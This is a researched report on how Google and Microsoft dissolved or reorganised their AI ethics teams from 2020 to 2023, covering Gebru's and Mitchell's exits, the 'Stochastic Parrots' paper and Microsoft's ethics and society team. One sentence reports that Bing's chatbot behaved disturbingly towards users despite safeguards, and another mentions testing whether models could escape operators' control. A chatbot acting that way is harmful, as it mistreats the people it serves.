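# How major AI companies dissolved or reorganised their safety and responsible-AI teams, 2020 to 2026

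## What these teams did and how a team can be dissolved

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) employ people to identify and limit the harm their systems may do. Much of this work concerns harms such as bias, privacy breaches, unsafe output and misuse. The industry now calls this part of the work responsible AI, but before about 2021 it was usually called AI ethics. Others work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, or on catastrophic risk, which is the risk of very large harm through, for example, biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system. Since 2020 Google, Microsoft, Meta (which owns Facebook) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) have each broken up, shrunk or absorbed teams that did such work.

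### Why companies created the teams

Most technology companies took up responsible AI in 2018, according to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of people who do this work in companies. The review therefore covers studies from 2018 onwards.

Public distrust of large technology companies was one reason AI ethics grew. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) connects that growth with this "techlash", a term the Financial Times chose as its word for 2018. The techlash grew out of the spread of disinformation online and the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Congress called executives to testify about election misinformation and competition.

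Some staff at AI companies also protested against military work. In April 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme whose AI could improve the targeting of drone strikes. Google decided not to renew the contract (Castelino, 2018, *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*). It was already drafting ethical principles that April, according to *Google Is Reportedly Drafting 'Ethical Principles' After Employee Fury* (Meyer, 2018). At Clarifai, a smaller AI company, Liz O'Sullivan resigned after the chief executive said that the company would probably supply technology for autonomous weapons (Fortune, 2019).

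Google published its AI principles in June 2018. They set out seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of application that Google would not pursue, including weapons. Microsoft also published principles, and Salesforce, a maker of business software, appointed a "chief ethical and human use" officer. In the Times-Republican's *Real or artificial?* (2019), one commentator described the trend as self-regulation under another name.

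When a company publishes a principle, somebody has to decide what it means for a particular product. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd observed a sudden rise in the money and staff that Silicon Valley assigned to ethics, and called the people in these new jobs "ethics owners". *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) offers a less generous explanation, that companies wanted to look ethical to a suspicious audience and fitted the work to their existing business incentives. Both explanations can be true of the same team. But to the extent that a team exists to answer public pressure, its position weakens when that pressure eases or moves to another subject.

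### What each kind of team could do

Job titles in this field are a poor guide to what people do, so it is more useful to sort teams by their work. The teams published research, reviewed products against company principles, helped design products, or tested the most capable models for catastrophic risk, and some did more than one of these.

**Published research.** Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019) reports 79 papers on AI ethics, fairness, explainability, privacy and security in a single year, along with 12 open-source tools. One of the papers proposed model cards, short documents that report a model's ethical considerations and the results of its fairness tests. Most alignment researchers also belong in this group. Publishing gives such a team an audience that its employer does not control, including regulators and rival companies, but no power over products. For *Minimum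 Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 AI ethics professionals at eight technology companies in 2023, many of whom thought the academic literature was hard to apply. Much fairness research, for instance, assumes that a company knows the race or sex of its users, which it often does not.

Management can also decide what research a team releases. Google reviewed one paper on synthetic speech before publication and allowed it to be published, but withheld the code and models because of the risk of misuse. According to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), the company changed its review process for research after "a prominent researcher left". A research team therefore depends on permission to publish as well as on its budget, and alignment research on large models also needs computing power (compute) to train, run and study them.

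In December 2018, Google described a three-tier process for reviewing projects against its AI principles. A "responsible innovation team" of social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists, lawyers and others, some of them part-time, ran the daily work and made the first assessments. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised where their knowledge applied. A council of senior executives handled the hardest cases. These groups completed more than 100 reviews in six months. Most projects already fitted the principles, but Google modified a few and held back a general-purpose facial recognition service.

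A review could stop a launch, but that decision belonged to people senior to those who did most of the reviewing. Google wrote in 2019 that senior experts had the authority to make launch decisions, while the responsible innovation team developed standards and precedents. Google's *An update on our work in responsible innovation* says a product team "can request" a review before launch, which suggests that at least some reviews depended on the product team asking. Ahlawat and colleagues found that reviews at some companies began as optional and became compulsory once leaders backed them. Reviewers could then insist on essential changes before release.

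A team gets that backing through its reporting line, the chain of managers above it who decide its budget, priorities and staff. A company can change the reporting line without changing the team's official duties. Google expanded its responsible innovation team in 2022 and then moved it into the company's compliance office, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022).

**Help with product design.** The specialists join a product team temporarily, hold office hours, or run fairness tests on request. For example, Google's translation service used to offer one translation per query, and it tended to make doctors male and nurses female. Google changed it to show both forms for some gender-neutral words, which required new data, a way to detect the relevant queries and a new translation system. Such work is slow because, as Moss and Metcalf (2020) put it in *Ethics Owners*,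 the industry is good at solutions that scale, while ethical harms are tied to particular contexts.

These teams could do little more than advise. Ali and colleagues, who conducted 25 interviews, mainly with current and former ethics workers, concluded that power lay with product managers, who controlled the time and resources for any change. One director at a large company told them that he had never needed to consult its fairness team. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed an applied scientist at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures. He or she joined a high-priority project three months before launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." Ahlawat and colleagues also found that ethics staff had far more control over measuring a problem than over fixing it, because measuring it doesn't disrupt anyone's schedule. A design team needs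 access to product groups above all, and in 2023 some teams still spent much of their time looking for groups willing to grant it.

**Testing frontier models.** A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Testers try to find out, preferably before release, whether such a model could give real help to someone planning a biological or cyber attack, or could escape its operators' control. The developer then compares the results with thresholds it set in advance.

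Under OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The testers' evidence may decide whether a launch goes ahead, but under this process they cannot halt one themselves. They also depend on others for early access to the model, compute, and enough time between the end of training and the launch to test properly.

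### Central teams and embedded staff

A central team is a group that does safety or ethics work for the whole company under its own leader. Embedded staff are specialists who work inside a product or research team and report to its managers. Companies can use both, and a central team may lend people to a product group for months while keeping them as members.

Each arrangement has a weakness. Central teams often supply toolkits, templates and training that nobody has to use, and local teams interpret the same principles differently, according to *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025). Embedded staff hear earlier what a product group is planning, which Ahlawat and colleagues consider an advantage. But the manager who decides their pay and promotion is also the one whose launch a warning would delay. A company that closes a central team usually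 promises that embedded staff will continue its work, perhaps better than before.

### How few people did the work

The best evidence on how these efforts were staffed at the start of the period comes from interviews that Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) conducted in late 2019 for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. They interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. Eleven did their responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official job. The other 15 had official roles, and seven of those had moved from another post in the same organisation. Fourteen worked alone.

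The volunteers had trouble getting credit for this work in their performance reviews. In several cases an organisation created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were already being prepared for release. One interviewee said that when someone raised the subject, people tended to ask "Whose job is this?" Bad publicity was among the most common reasons organisations acted at all, and some practitioners used the prospect of an exposé by the investigative newsroom ProPublica to win arguments in meetings.

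These figures come from a small sample and don't describe the industry as a whole. Rakova and colleagues found people through personal recommendation, left out anyone who did only research, and included people at firms that use AI but don't develop it. The largest developers had more people involved in this work. Google reported in 2019 that more than forty of its teams had taken part in applying its principles, though taking part did not mean having a full-time post. But the sample also leaves out companies where nobody did this work, since everyone in it did at least some.

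Rakova and colleagues also ran a workshop at a machine learning conference, where several groups of participants demanded that somebody be able to veto an AI system and that other considerations not override the veto.

Staffing has improved since, but less than the spread of job titles might suggest. Deng and colleagues found more specialised roles and routine procedures in studies from 2023 onwards. Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers they reviewed mention that companies often give this work a lower priority than other AI development, and practitioners still describe their teams as badly understaffed. A single executive's support could decide whether a team grew or survived. One person whom Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed said that such teams' work "really can be wiped out overnight", and employers laid off several interviewees shortly before or after their interviews.

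### How a team ends

A team is dissolved when it stops existing as a unit, whether its members lose their jobs, move elsewhere or join another group. Two of the routes below can end a team in practice even though it formally remains, at least for a while.

| Route | What happens to the members | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Layoff | They lose their jobs | Documents and tools, and perhaps a few people in other groups |
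| Transfer of members | They join other teams and report to those teams' managers | The expertise, without a common leader or budget |
| Removal of leaders | Most stay at first | The team, without the person who argued for it |
| Merger under a new executive | They move together into a larger group | The work, in competition with the larger group's other tasks |
| Loss of mandate | They stay | The name, without the authority, access or resources that gave it weight |

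Teams are often dissolved in more than one way. For example, a company may dismiss a team's leader one month and merge the remaining staff into another group the next, and some of them may then resign.

"Disbanded" and "reorganised" can describe the same event. Suppose a central team has twenty members. The company dismisses the director and four others, moves ten people to product groups and places the last five under the head of research. A former member can fairly say the company disbanded the team, since no unit with that leader, budget and purpose still exists. It is also fair for the company to call this a reorganisation, since fifteen of the twenty still work there, possibly on similar problems. Neither description covers whether anyone still has the time and standing to object to a launch.

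Companies also have reason to prefer the milder word "reorganisation" because they reorganise all the time. Ali and colleagues describe constant "reorgs" as a normal part of fast software development; one of their interviewees, an intern, had three bosses in three months. A reorganisation with no hostile purpose can still do damage, because ethics staff with little formal authority rely on personal relationships with product teams, and reorganising breaks many of those relationships at once.

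Three questions help establish what happened to a team, whatever the change is called. The first is what triggered it, such as company-wide layoffs, a dispute over a paper or a launch, a leader's departure, or a new strategy. The second is who left, and whether they resigned or the company dismissed them. A count of departures on the day of the announcement can be too low or too high, because some people who are transferred resign within months and some who are laid off find another job at the company. The third is who does the work now. This is the hardest to answer from outside, because a company can name the group that took over a task without disclosing how many people work on it, what they are allowed to see, or whether product managers have to listen to them.

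## Google's Ethical AI team, 2020 to 2022

Google's Ethical AI team was a group of about a dozen researchers in Google Brain, one of the company's AI laboratories. Between December 2020 and February 2021, the team lost both its leaders, and Google merged the remaining members with other groups under a new executive. The conflict began over a paper about large language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word.

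### What the team did

*What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) gives the fullest account of the Ethical AI team's history. Margaret Mitchell moved from Microsoft to Google in 2016 to work on fairness in AI, and formed the team in late 2017. Timnit Gebru joined as co-leader in September 2018. She was already known for a study with Joy Buolamwini of MIT, which found that commercial software for guessing a person's gender from a photograph was almost perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women.

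The team's main job was research, but Mitchell also wanted to change Google's products. Google's cloud division adopted the team's model cards to show the public how well, for example, its face detection worked on different kinds of images. The team also noticed that Smart Reply, the Gmail feature that suggests short answers, treated engineers as men. One member raised this privately with an engineer on the project, and after more conversations Google stopped the feature from using gendered pronouns. The team also helped persuade Google to offer facial recognition only for identifying public figures, and only to media customers it had vetted, while Microsoft and Amazon were selling facial recognition services for almost any purpose.

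All of this depended on persuasion. Mitchell sometimes wrote code for product teams herself, because Google did not regularly assign engineers to such work.

Google's other responsible AI groups had closer ties to the company's business priorities. Ethical AI had a wider range, hiring sociologists and anthropologists, and its members published papers that questioned the industry's focus on massive scale. But it was left out of some important discussions. In September 2020, 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models. Two other responsible AI groups attended, but Ethical AI was not invited.

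Relations with management were already poor. In 2019 Gebru, Mitchell and two colleagues circulated a document about the treatment of women in Google's research teams, and Gebru often criticised the company's diversity programmes. Some colleagues found her too confrontational. One researcher told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm".

### What "Stochastic Parrots" argued

In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models. She hadn't, and they decided to write a paper together. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three other members of the team. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) reviewed existing research on the costs and risks of these models and reported no new experiments.

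Bender and colleagues began with the emissions and expense of training language models. An earlier study had estimated that one procedure that automatically searched for a better model design emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. Training a basic version of BERT, the language model that Google used in its search engine, took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. The same study put the computing cost of a tiny improvement in machine translation (0.1 points on a standard accuracy score) at about $150,000, a price that keeps poorer institutions out of the research. Bender and colleagues also objected that the people who suffer most from climate change benefit least from the models. The Maldives may be under water by 2100, for example, but nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

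Bender and colleagues also argued that a larger collection of web pages is not necessarily more representative. OpenAI gathered the text for its GPT-2 model from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of American Reddit users were men. Filters can make the imbalance worse. The makers of one data set discarded every page that contained any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex, which also reduces the share of writing by and for LGBTQ people. Models trained on web text pick up its stereotypes and abuse. They also fall behind as social attitudes and vocabulary change, because full retraining is too expensive to do often. Nobody can check properly for these faults in a collection too large to document, so Bender and colleagues recommended that developers collect only as much text as they could afford to document.

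Bender and colleagues also thought the field was putting its effort in the wrong place. Language models were scoring well on tests designed to measure understanding, but they argued that the models understood nothing, because they learn only from the form of language, not its meaning. Some models had succeeded by exploiting accidental cues in the test questions. In their view, work on raising these scores took time away from other approaches, including ones that use smaller and more carefully chosen data. This argument was the most contestable part of the paper, but Google's published objections were not about it.

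The paper's title refers to the last of its main arguments, that a language model joins pieces of language according to probability but "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". People who read fluent text still assume that somebody meant it, so an extremist group could use a model to fill a message board with invented supporters and attract recruits. Mistakes can also do harm. In 2017 Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. Another risk described in the paper is that people can extract personal information from a model's training data, more easily from larger models.

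Bender and colleagues asked researchers to weigh these costs before starting a project, and to consider whether the field needed ever larger models. One academic who read the submitted version of the paper called it "middle of the road", according to Simonite. But the question of whether larger models were needed was awkward for Google, whose researchers were then building more powerful successors to BERT.

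### The demand to retract the paper

Google had tightened its control over research publications earlier in 2020. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters report, describes a policy that three employees dated to June. The policy asked researchers to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before studying any of dozens of subjects, including bias in Google's own services. A senior manager gave instructions to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in one paper on content recommendation systems. The draft had raised concerns about disinformation and political polarisation, but the published version instead stated that such systems can promote accurate information and diversity of content. Reuters could not establish whether "Stochastic Parrots" went through this extra review.

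In October Gebru told Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, that she was writing the paper, and he replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it". In November Megan Kacholia, a vice-president above Gebru's manager, called her to a video meeting at short notice and told her to retract the paper or remove the names of the Google authors by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving.

Gebru and Mitchell reported to Samy Bengio, a veteran researcher whom they considered an ally. Kacholia gave Bengio a document listing the paper's supposed faults and told him to read it aloud to Gebru rather than send it to her. According to Gebru's recollection and notes, the objections were that the paper treated subjects "casually", that it was too bleak, and that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems. Nobody told her who had written the document. She replied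 with six pages of comments and asked how she could revise the paper.

On 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one, she told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise she would leave, once she had time to ensure that her departure would not destabilise the team. The other went to an internal list for women at Google Brain and their allies, and Platformer later published it in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. In it, Gebru accused the company of silencing marginalised people and told her colleagues to stop writing diversity documents, since nobody was accountable for the results, and to think about pressure from outside.

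Kacholia answered the next day that Google could not agree to the conditions. "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects," she wrote, adding that parts of the email to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

Google calls Gebru's departure a resignation, and she calls it a firing. She had written that she would leave at a later date if Google refused her conditions. Google instead ended her employment at once and gave her conduct as a reason, so "resignation" describes her offer more accurately than it describes how she left.

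Dean defended the decision in an email to staff. He wrote that Gebru and her co-authors had given one day's notice before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had submitted the paper without waiting for comments. Gebru said she had sent it to more than 30 researchers and had told the policy and public relations staff about it before she began writing. She said that in two months those staff had only asked her for updates. Her team said Google applied its review policy "unevenly", as The Verge Today (2020) reported. Even by Dean's account, the paper was approved for submission before other reviewers rejected it.

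Dean also objected that the paper ignored research on more efficient models and ways to reduce bias. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) found that the draft had 128 references. The draft mentioned work on reducing the size and cost of models and on measuring their bias, but argued that this work had not gone far enough. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

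In February 2021 Dean made a more specific criticism, telling a staff meeting that it was a problem to cite environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring better figures, according to a Reuters report on a recording of the meeting (BusinessLIVE, *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals*, 2021). Gebru defended the citation. An error that large would be serious for the section on energy, but would not affect the arguments about data and misleading text. It would also normally be a reason to revise a paper, which Gebru had offered to do. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

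The paper's quality is therefore a weak explanation for the order to retract it, but the real motive is still uncertain. Simonite could not establish who made the decision. Some staff believed Google wanted to suppress criticism of a technology with commercial potential, and one said resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. Others suspected that rival responsible AI groups thought Gebru was encroaching on their work. Google said it kept the reviewers' comments from her because managers feared she would spread them around the company. These explanations are compatible with one another and with the earlier quarrels over diversity.

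Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed an open letter supporting Gebru, and nine Democrats in Congress wrote to Pichai. Two weeks after her exit, the rest of the team asked Pichai to reinstate her and to remove Kacholia from their reporting line. "We have lost trust in her as a leader," they wrote, according to Fortune (2020). The paper appeared in 2021 with no Google affiliation. It named four of its seven authors, one of them as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and included a note that an employer had required some authors to remove their names.

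### Mitchell's dismissal and the merger under Croak

Mitchell publicly blamed racism and sexism at Google for Gebru's removal. She also used a script to search her company email for examples of discrimination against Gebru. In January 2021 Google locked her out of its network and began an investigation, saying its security software had detected her removing large amounts of data. It dismissed her on 19 February.

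Google said it fired Mitchell for several breaches of its code of conduct and security policies, including the "exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees", VentureBeat reported. Mitchell wrote that she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and Gebru's firing. *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (Kahn, 2021) reports that the Alphabet Workers Union, to which Mitchell belonged, had worried since the lockout that Google was retaliating against her. Both sides agree that she used software to search her email, but they disagree about whether her purpose excused it. Google described the documents only in general terms, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how serious the breach was.

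The day before Mitchell's dismissal, Google had placed the team under Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering who had been responsible for the reliability of its services. Her new centre for responsible AI combined ten teams in Google Research, including other fairness groups and people working on technology for disabled users. Croak reported directly to Dean, and Kacholia no longer oversaw the researchers, according to *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021). This met one of the staff's demands, but Google did not reinstate Gebru.

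Several members of Ethical AI learned about their new leader, Marian Croak, from a Bloomberg report published late on the evening before Google announced her appointment. The announcement was an interview, *Marian Croak's vision for responsible AI at Google* (Moghadam, 2021), with a video in which Croak called for people in the field to talk to each other in a "more diplomatic way". VentureBeat noted that she did not mention large language models, and that the announcement mentioned neither Gebru nor Mitchell. Croak knew about the dispute. She had asked Gebru for a copy of the paper before it began, and had moderated a meeting between managers and researchers a few days after Gebru's exit. Gebru, who had confided in Croak, called it "incredibly hurtful" to see her legitimise what Dean and his subordinates had done.

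On 19 February Dean also announced the end of an internal inquiry into Gebru's departure and apologised that Google had not handled the departure more sensitively. Google dismissed Mitchell within hours of the apology.

The reorganisation took the remaining members of Ethical AI away from Bengio and reduced his responsibilities. He resigned on 6 April after 14 years at Google and went on to Apple. His farewell email did not mention Gebru, Mitchell or the dispute (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021, *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group*).

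Google kept the Ethical AI team but removed its leaders, who had built the team, chosen its subjects and argued with executives on its behalf. It then merged the rest of the team into a larger organisation. Some of the original researchers were still there a year later, but the manager who had supported the leaders had also gone.

### What Google promised and what changed

Google lost standing among researchers as a result. The main conference on fairness and technology dropped it as a sponsor. Luke Stark, an academic in Canada, turned down a $60,000 Google grant, although he had considered the team a strong example of what corporate researchers could do. Dean admitted in May 2021 that Google had suffered a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics. The company responded with promises about research review and staffing.

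At the February staff meeting, Dean conceded that the review of sensitive topics "is and was confusing" and said he had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Another executive, Maggie Johnson, promised a questionnaire to assess each project's risk. Google would introduce it by the end of June, and most papers would need no extra vetting.

Shortly before these promises, on 8 February, the Google researcher Nicholas Carlini emailed hundreds of colleagues to complain about edits to a paper he had co-written on how language models can leak their training data. According to Carlini, company lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks". He said they had also made him and his co-authors delete the finding that a model had leaked copyrighted text, along with references to Google technology. Google denied trying to control the paper's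 tone and said it had corrected legal terms that were used inaccurately.

The clearer rules did not necessarily give researchers more freedom. A Google source told Simonite that future projects on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Alex Hanna, a senior research scientist on the Ethical AI team who left in February 2022, described the review process as arduous and "arbitrary", and said results varied greatly between reviewers. Google declined to tell the newsletter Tech Brew in 2022 whether it had made any changes.

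In May 2021 Croak announced that her organisation would double to 200 researchers over the coming years. According to Mickle's *Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff* (2021), she added that Pichai had committed to a larger operating budget for a team that evaluates code and products. That week, Tech Brew's *What on earth are they doing?* (2021) reported that Google had given no timetable or funding details.

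A year later, Google had still given no figures for changes in staff and funding. It declined to provide them, or a timetable, for Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team*. Hanna said the promised doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Croak said only that Google was continuing to expand its responsible AI teams and its investment in them.

The one published staff number does not show whether Croak's organisation had doubled. Jana (2022), in *Lift as you lead*, a post on Google's own blog, put the staff at "more than 200 people", but this total combined Croak's researchers with Google's separate team of principles reviewers. Hanna's statement is not conclusive either, since she had already left and Google had promised the growth over several years.

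Hanna left for the Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (DAIR), an independent organisation Gebru had founded. Dylan Baker, a software engineer on the Ethical AI team, went with her. Gebru had been raising money for such an institute since at least June 2021, and modelled it on the Google team and on Black in AI, a network for Black researchers she had helped to start. She wanted to give people in the field an alternative to military or Google funding. In Time's *Timnit Gebru on Not Waiting for Big Tech to Fix AI* (2022), she argued that people harmed by technology should be able to imagine the future they want. At DAIR, Hanna and Baker were no longer bound by Google's publication rules, but they also lost access to its products.

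Access to products was limited inside Google too. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Croak's organisation, told Tech Brew that groups such as Search, Ads and YouTube did not have to get an ethics review from it. He said his colleagues had to persuade them that ethics work would make a product better, and if they failed, the product went ahead anyway. Some teams that hear from customers when something goes wrong, including YouTube and Safe Search, did ask for reviews. Google had just put Lemoine on paid leave when the article appeared, but he thought the company was "heading in the right direction".

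Managers, by contrast, saw benefits in the merger. Tulsee Doshi, the organisation's head of product, said it had brought more structure, more leadership and greater visibility from the top of the company. She said groups that had worked separately now shared goals and could collaborate more easily. She gave the example of model cards, for which the organisation was building a tool to produce them more automatically across Google. The work continued, and in January 2023 *Google Research, 2022 & beyond* (Croak, 2023) described a year of foundational, social and applied research on responsible AI.

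Doshi's claim is plausible, since the organisation's leader reported directly to the head of AI research and a tool that many teams use can do more good than another paper. But it does not address Lemoine's point, because a team can be visible to executives and still have no say over a launch. Baker saw no change in the balance of power, saying "If they wanted to fire everybody tomorrow, they could," and Hanna said the merger had not widened the organisation's remit.

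## Microsoft's ethics and society team, 2020 to 2023

By March 2023, technology companies had laid off more than 300,000 people in little over a year, according to Bove's *Microsoft and Amazon have cut their AI ethics teams* (2023). Meta cut 11,000 jobs in November 2022 and announced 10,000 more cuts the following March. Microsoft announced 10,000 in January 2023 and sometimes closed entire teams, according to Mackie's *AI Ethics Team Gutted at Microsoft* (2023). Bove reported that AI ethics teams were among the first to be cut. Amazon, for example, laid off the ethical AI unit at Twitch, its live-streaming service.

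Twitter had closed its ethics team in November 2022. The Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team (META, unrelated to the company Meta) worked to make Twitter's algorithms fairer and easier to inspect. Within days of taking over, Elon Musk laid off about 3,700 people, almost half the workforce, including the whole ethics team. He said he had no choice because Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day, The Quint reported. Those losses explain the scale of the cuts better than the choice of teams. The ethics staff had expected to be a target and hurried to publish months of research before Musk arrived. In an interview excerpted by the Berkman Klein Center (2023), Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team, said such work was scientific but people mistook it for part of a "woke liberal agenda".

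Microsoft closed its ethics and society team during the same wave of layoffs, but in very different circumstances, because it was investing heavily in AI and the team had already lost most of its members.

### How the team turned principles into design practice

Microsoft formally adopted six AI principles in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The ethics and society team employed user researchers, designers, engineers, psychologists and ethicists to help product teams apply these principles, as its leader explained in Microsoft's *Responsible innovation*.

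One of the team's methods was a card game called Judgment Call, which Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy presented in *Judgment Call the Game* (2019). Players choose a real or fictional product and list the people it affects directly, affects indirectly or leaves out. Each player then draws a star rating, one of those people and one of Microsoft's principles, and writes a review of the product from that person's point of view. For example, if the product screened job applications, a player who drew one star, a rejected applicant and fairness would write the applicant's complaint. In UXP2's guide to the method, *Judgment Call The Game*, the players finish by sharing and discussing their reviews. The team's leader thought a game helped because most people avoid conflict and it is easier to criticise a colleague's product when playing a role, but acknowledged that it did not replace proper user research.

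The team published the game as part of a "responsible innovation" toolkit, together with two other methods, harms modelling and community juries. Harms modelling borrows from threat modelling, in which software engineers look for ways to attack their own system. A product team considers four kinds of harm: injury, denial of important services, infringement of human rights, and damage to democracy and society. It then rates each possible harm by factors such as severity and likelihood. A community jury is a meeting of one and a half to three hours, with a neutral moderator, between the product team and people the technology would affect. The jurors question experts and help to work out solutions.

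Microsoft set up the Office of Responsible AI in 2019 to write company-wide rules and organise their enforcement, including reviews of sensitive uses of AI. Microsoft published the second version of the Office's main rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, in 2022. In Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, a former member of the ethics and society team described how its work differed from the Office's. People would read the Office's principles and say they didn't know how these applied. The team would show them, and also "create rules in areas where there were none".

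Natasha Crampton, who ran the Office of Responsible AI, reported to Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, while the ethics and society team was part of Microsoft's AI organisation. The team therefore answered to executives who were also responsible for getting AI products to customers.

### From about 30 people to none

The team had about 30 people at its largest, in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 reduced it to about seven, and most of the others moved elsewhere in Microsoft. John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president for AI, explained the decision at a meeting with the team, and Platformer obtained a recording.

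Montgomery said the pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, was "very very high" to move OpenAI's newest models, and the ones after them, "into customers hands at a very high speed". He said much of the team would therefore move to other parts of the organisation.

One employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, saying the company's negative effects on society were significant and had always concerned the team. He refused, saying "the pressures remain the same". But he said the team was "evolving" and not going away. Product teams would do more of the work and take over some of the central group's abilities and responsibilities.

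The remaining members found they were too few to carry out their plans. They were then working on the risks of putting OpenAI's technology into Microsoft's products. On 6 March 2023, about five months after the reorganisation, they joined a video call for what the invitation called a "business critical update" from Montgomery, and learned that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all.

Microsoft had a clear commercial reason to move quickly. It told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. It had invested $11 billion in OpenAI, by Platformer's count, and had just relaunched Bing with a chatbot. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, noted that the chatbot's safeguards had failed to stop it from behaving disturbingly towards users.

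Crampton gave Microsoft's explanation two months later in *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023). She wrote that in 2022 Microsoft had put more money into the team responsible for its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models, and had moved former ethics and society members into user research and design teams. It then made "the hard decision to wind down the remainder", which affected seven people. Crampton said Microsoft had learned from its experience with privacy, security and accessibility to spread responsible AI work across the company, because no single team could achieve the goals of that work.

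The two accounts agree on how many people remained and where many of the others went, but Crampton did not give pressure to ship quickly as a reason. The recording is better evidence about the October decision than a public post written after bad publicity, because Montgomery was explaining the decision to the people it affected. But he also talked about moving the work into product teams, so Microsoft didn't invent that argument afterwards. Both motives could have been real, since a company in a hurry may also believe that specialists are more useful inside product teams, even though splitting them up makes it harder for them to object as a group.

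The evidence about the final cut is weaker. Mackie attributed it largely to pressure from Nadella and Scott, but the recording was made five months before the cut. The company-wide layoffs gave Microsoft an opportunity to cut the team, but seven salaries would have added little to the savings from 10,000 job cuts. The layoffs also cannot explain most of the team's decline, because the October reorganisation came three months before Microsoft announced them.

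Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, told Meyer that when she had visited Microsoft several years earlier, the company had built ethical principles into work across the organisation. She believed it wanted to do the right thing, but thought the effort was "probably not long-term stable" without the additional central team.

### The Image Creator memo

The team gave advice but had little control over the result. In 2022, for example, it wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E model to turn written descriptions into pictures.

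Testers had typed in little more than an artist's name and a medium, such as painting or photography. The team wrote that the resulting pictures were "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". Anyone could produce a convincing imitation of an artist's work for free, which threatened the artist's income and reputation. The team also warned that complaints from artists and a hostile public reaction could damage Microsoft's brand.

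The team was also concerned about ownership. In 2022 OpenAI had changed its terms to give users full ownership of the images they made with DALL-E. The team considered it "ethically suspect" to tell users they owned an image if the software had reproduced someone else's picture. It also thought that few artists had agreed to let their work be used as training data, and that many didn't know how easily people could now generate variations on it. In February 2023 the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of a rival image generator, accusing it of improperly using more than 12 million images.

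The team proposed several safeguards, two of which Platformer described. Microsoft could stop users from entering living artists' names, or create a marketplace that offered an artist's own work to anyone who searched for their name. Employees said Microsoft adopted neither before it launched the tool in a few countries in October 2022. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address concerns in the memo and that the memo had led to further work by its responsible AI staff.

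These statements are consistent, since Microsoft could have rejected both proposals and changed something else. But Microsoft named no specific change in its reply, as Platformer reported it, so the company's own statement is the only evidence that it changed anything before launch.

The later rules for artists' names are public. PC Gamer's *Bing's AI image generator allows artists to 'limit' its access* reported an early promise, in a Q&A about the tool, that living artists could limit the images associated with them by reporting their names to Microsoft. Microsoft's *What is Image Creator?* shows that the company had extended the offer to celebrities and organisations by May 2024, and its *Frequently asked questions* shows that the same arrangement was in place in June 2026.

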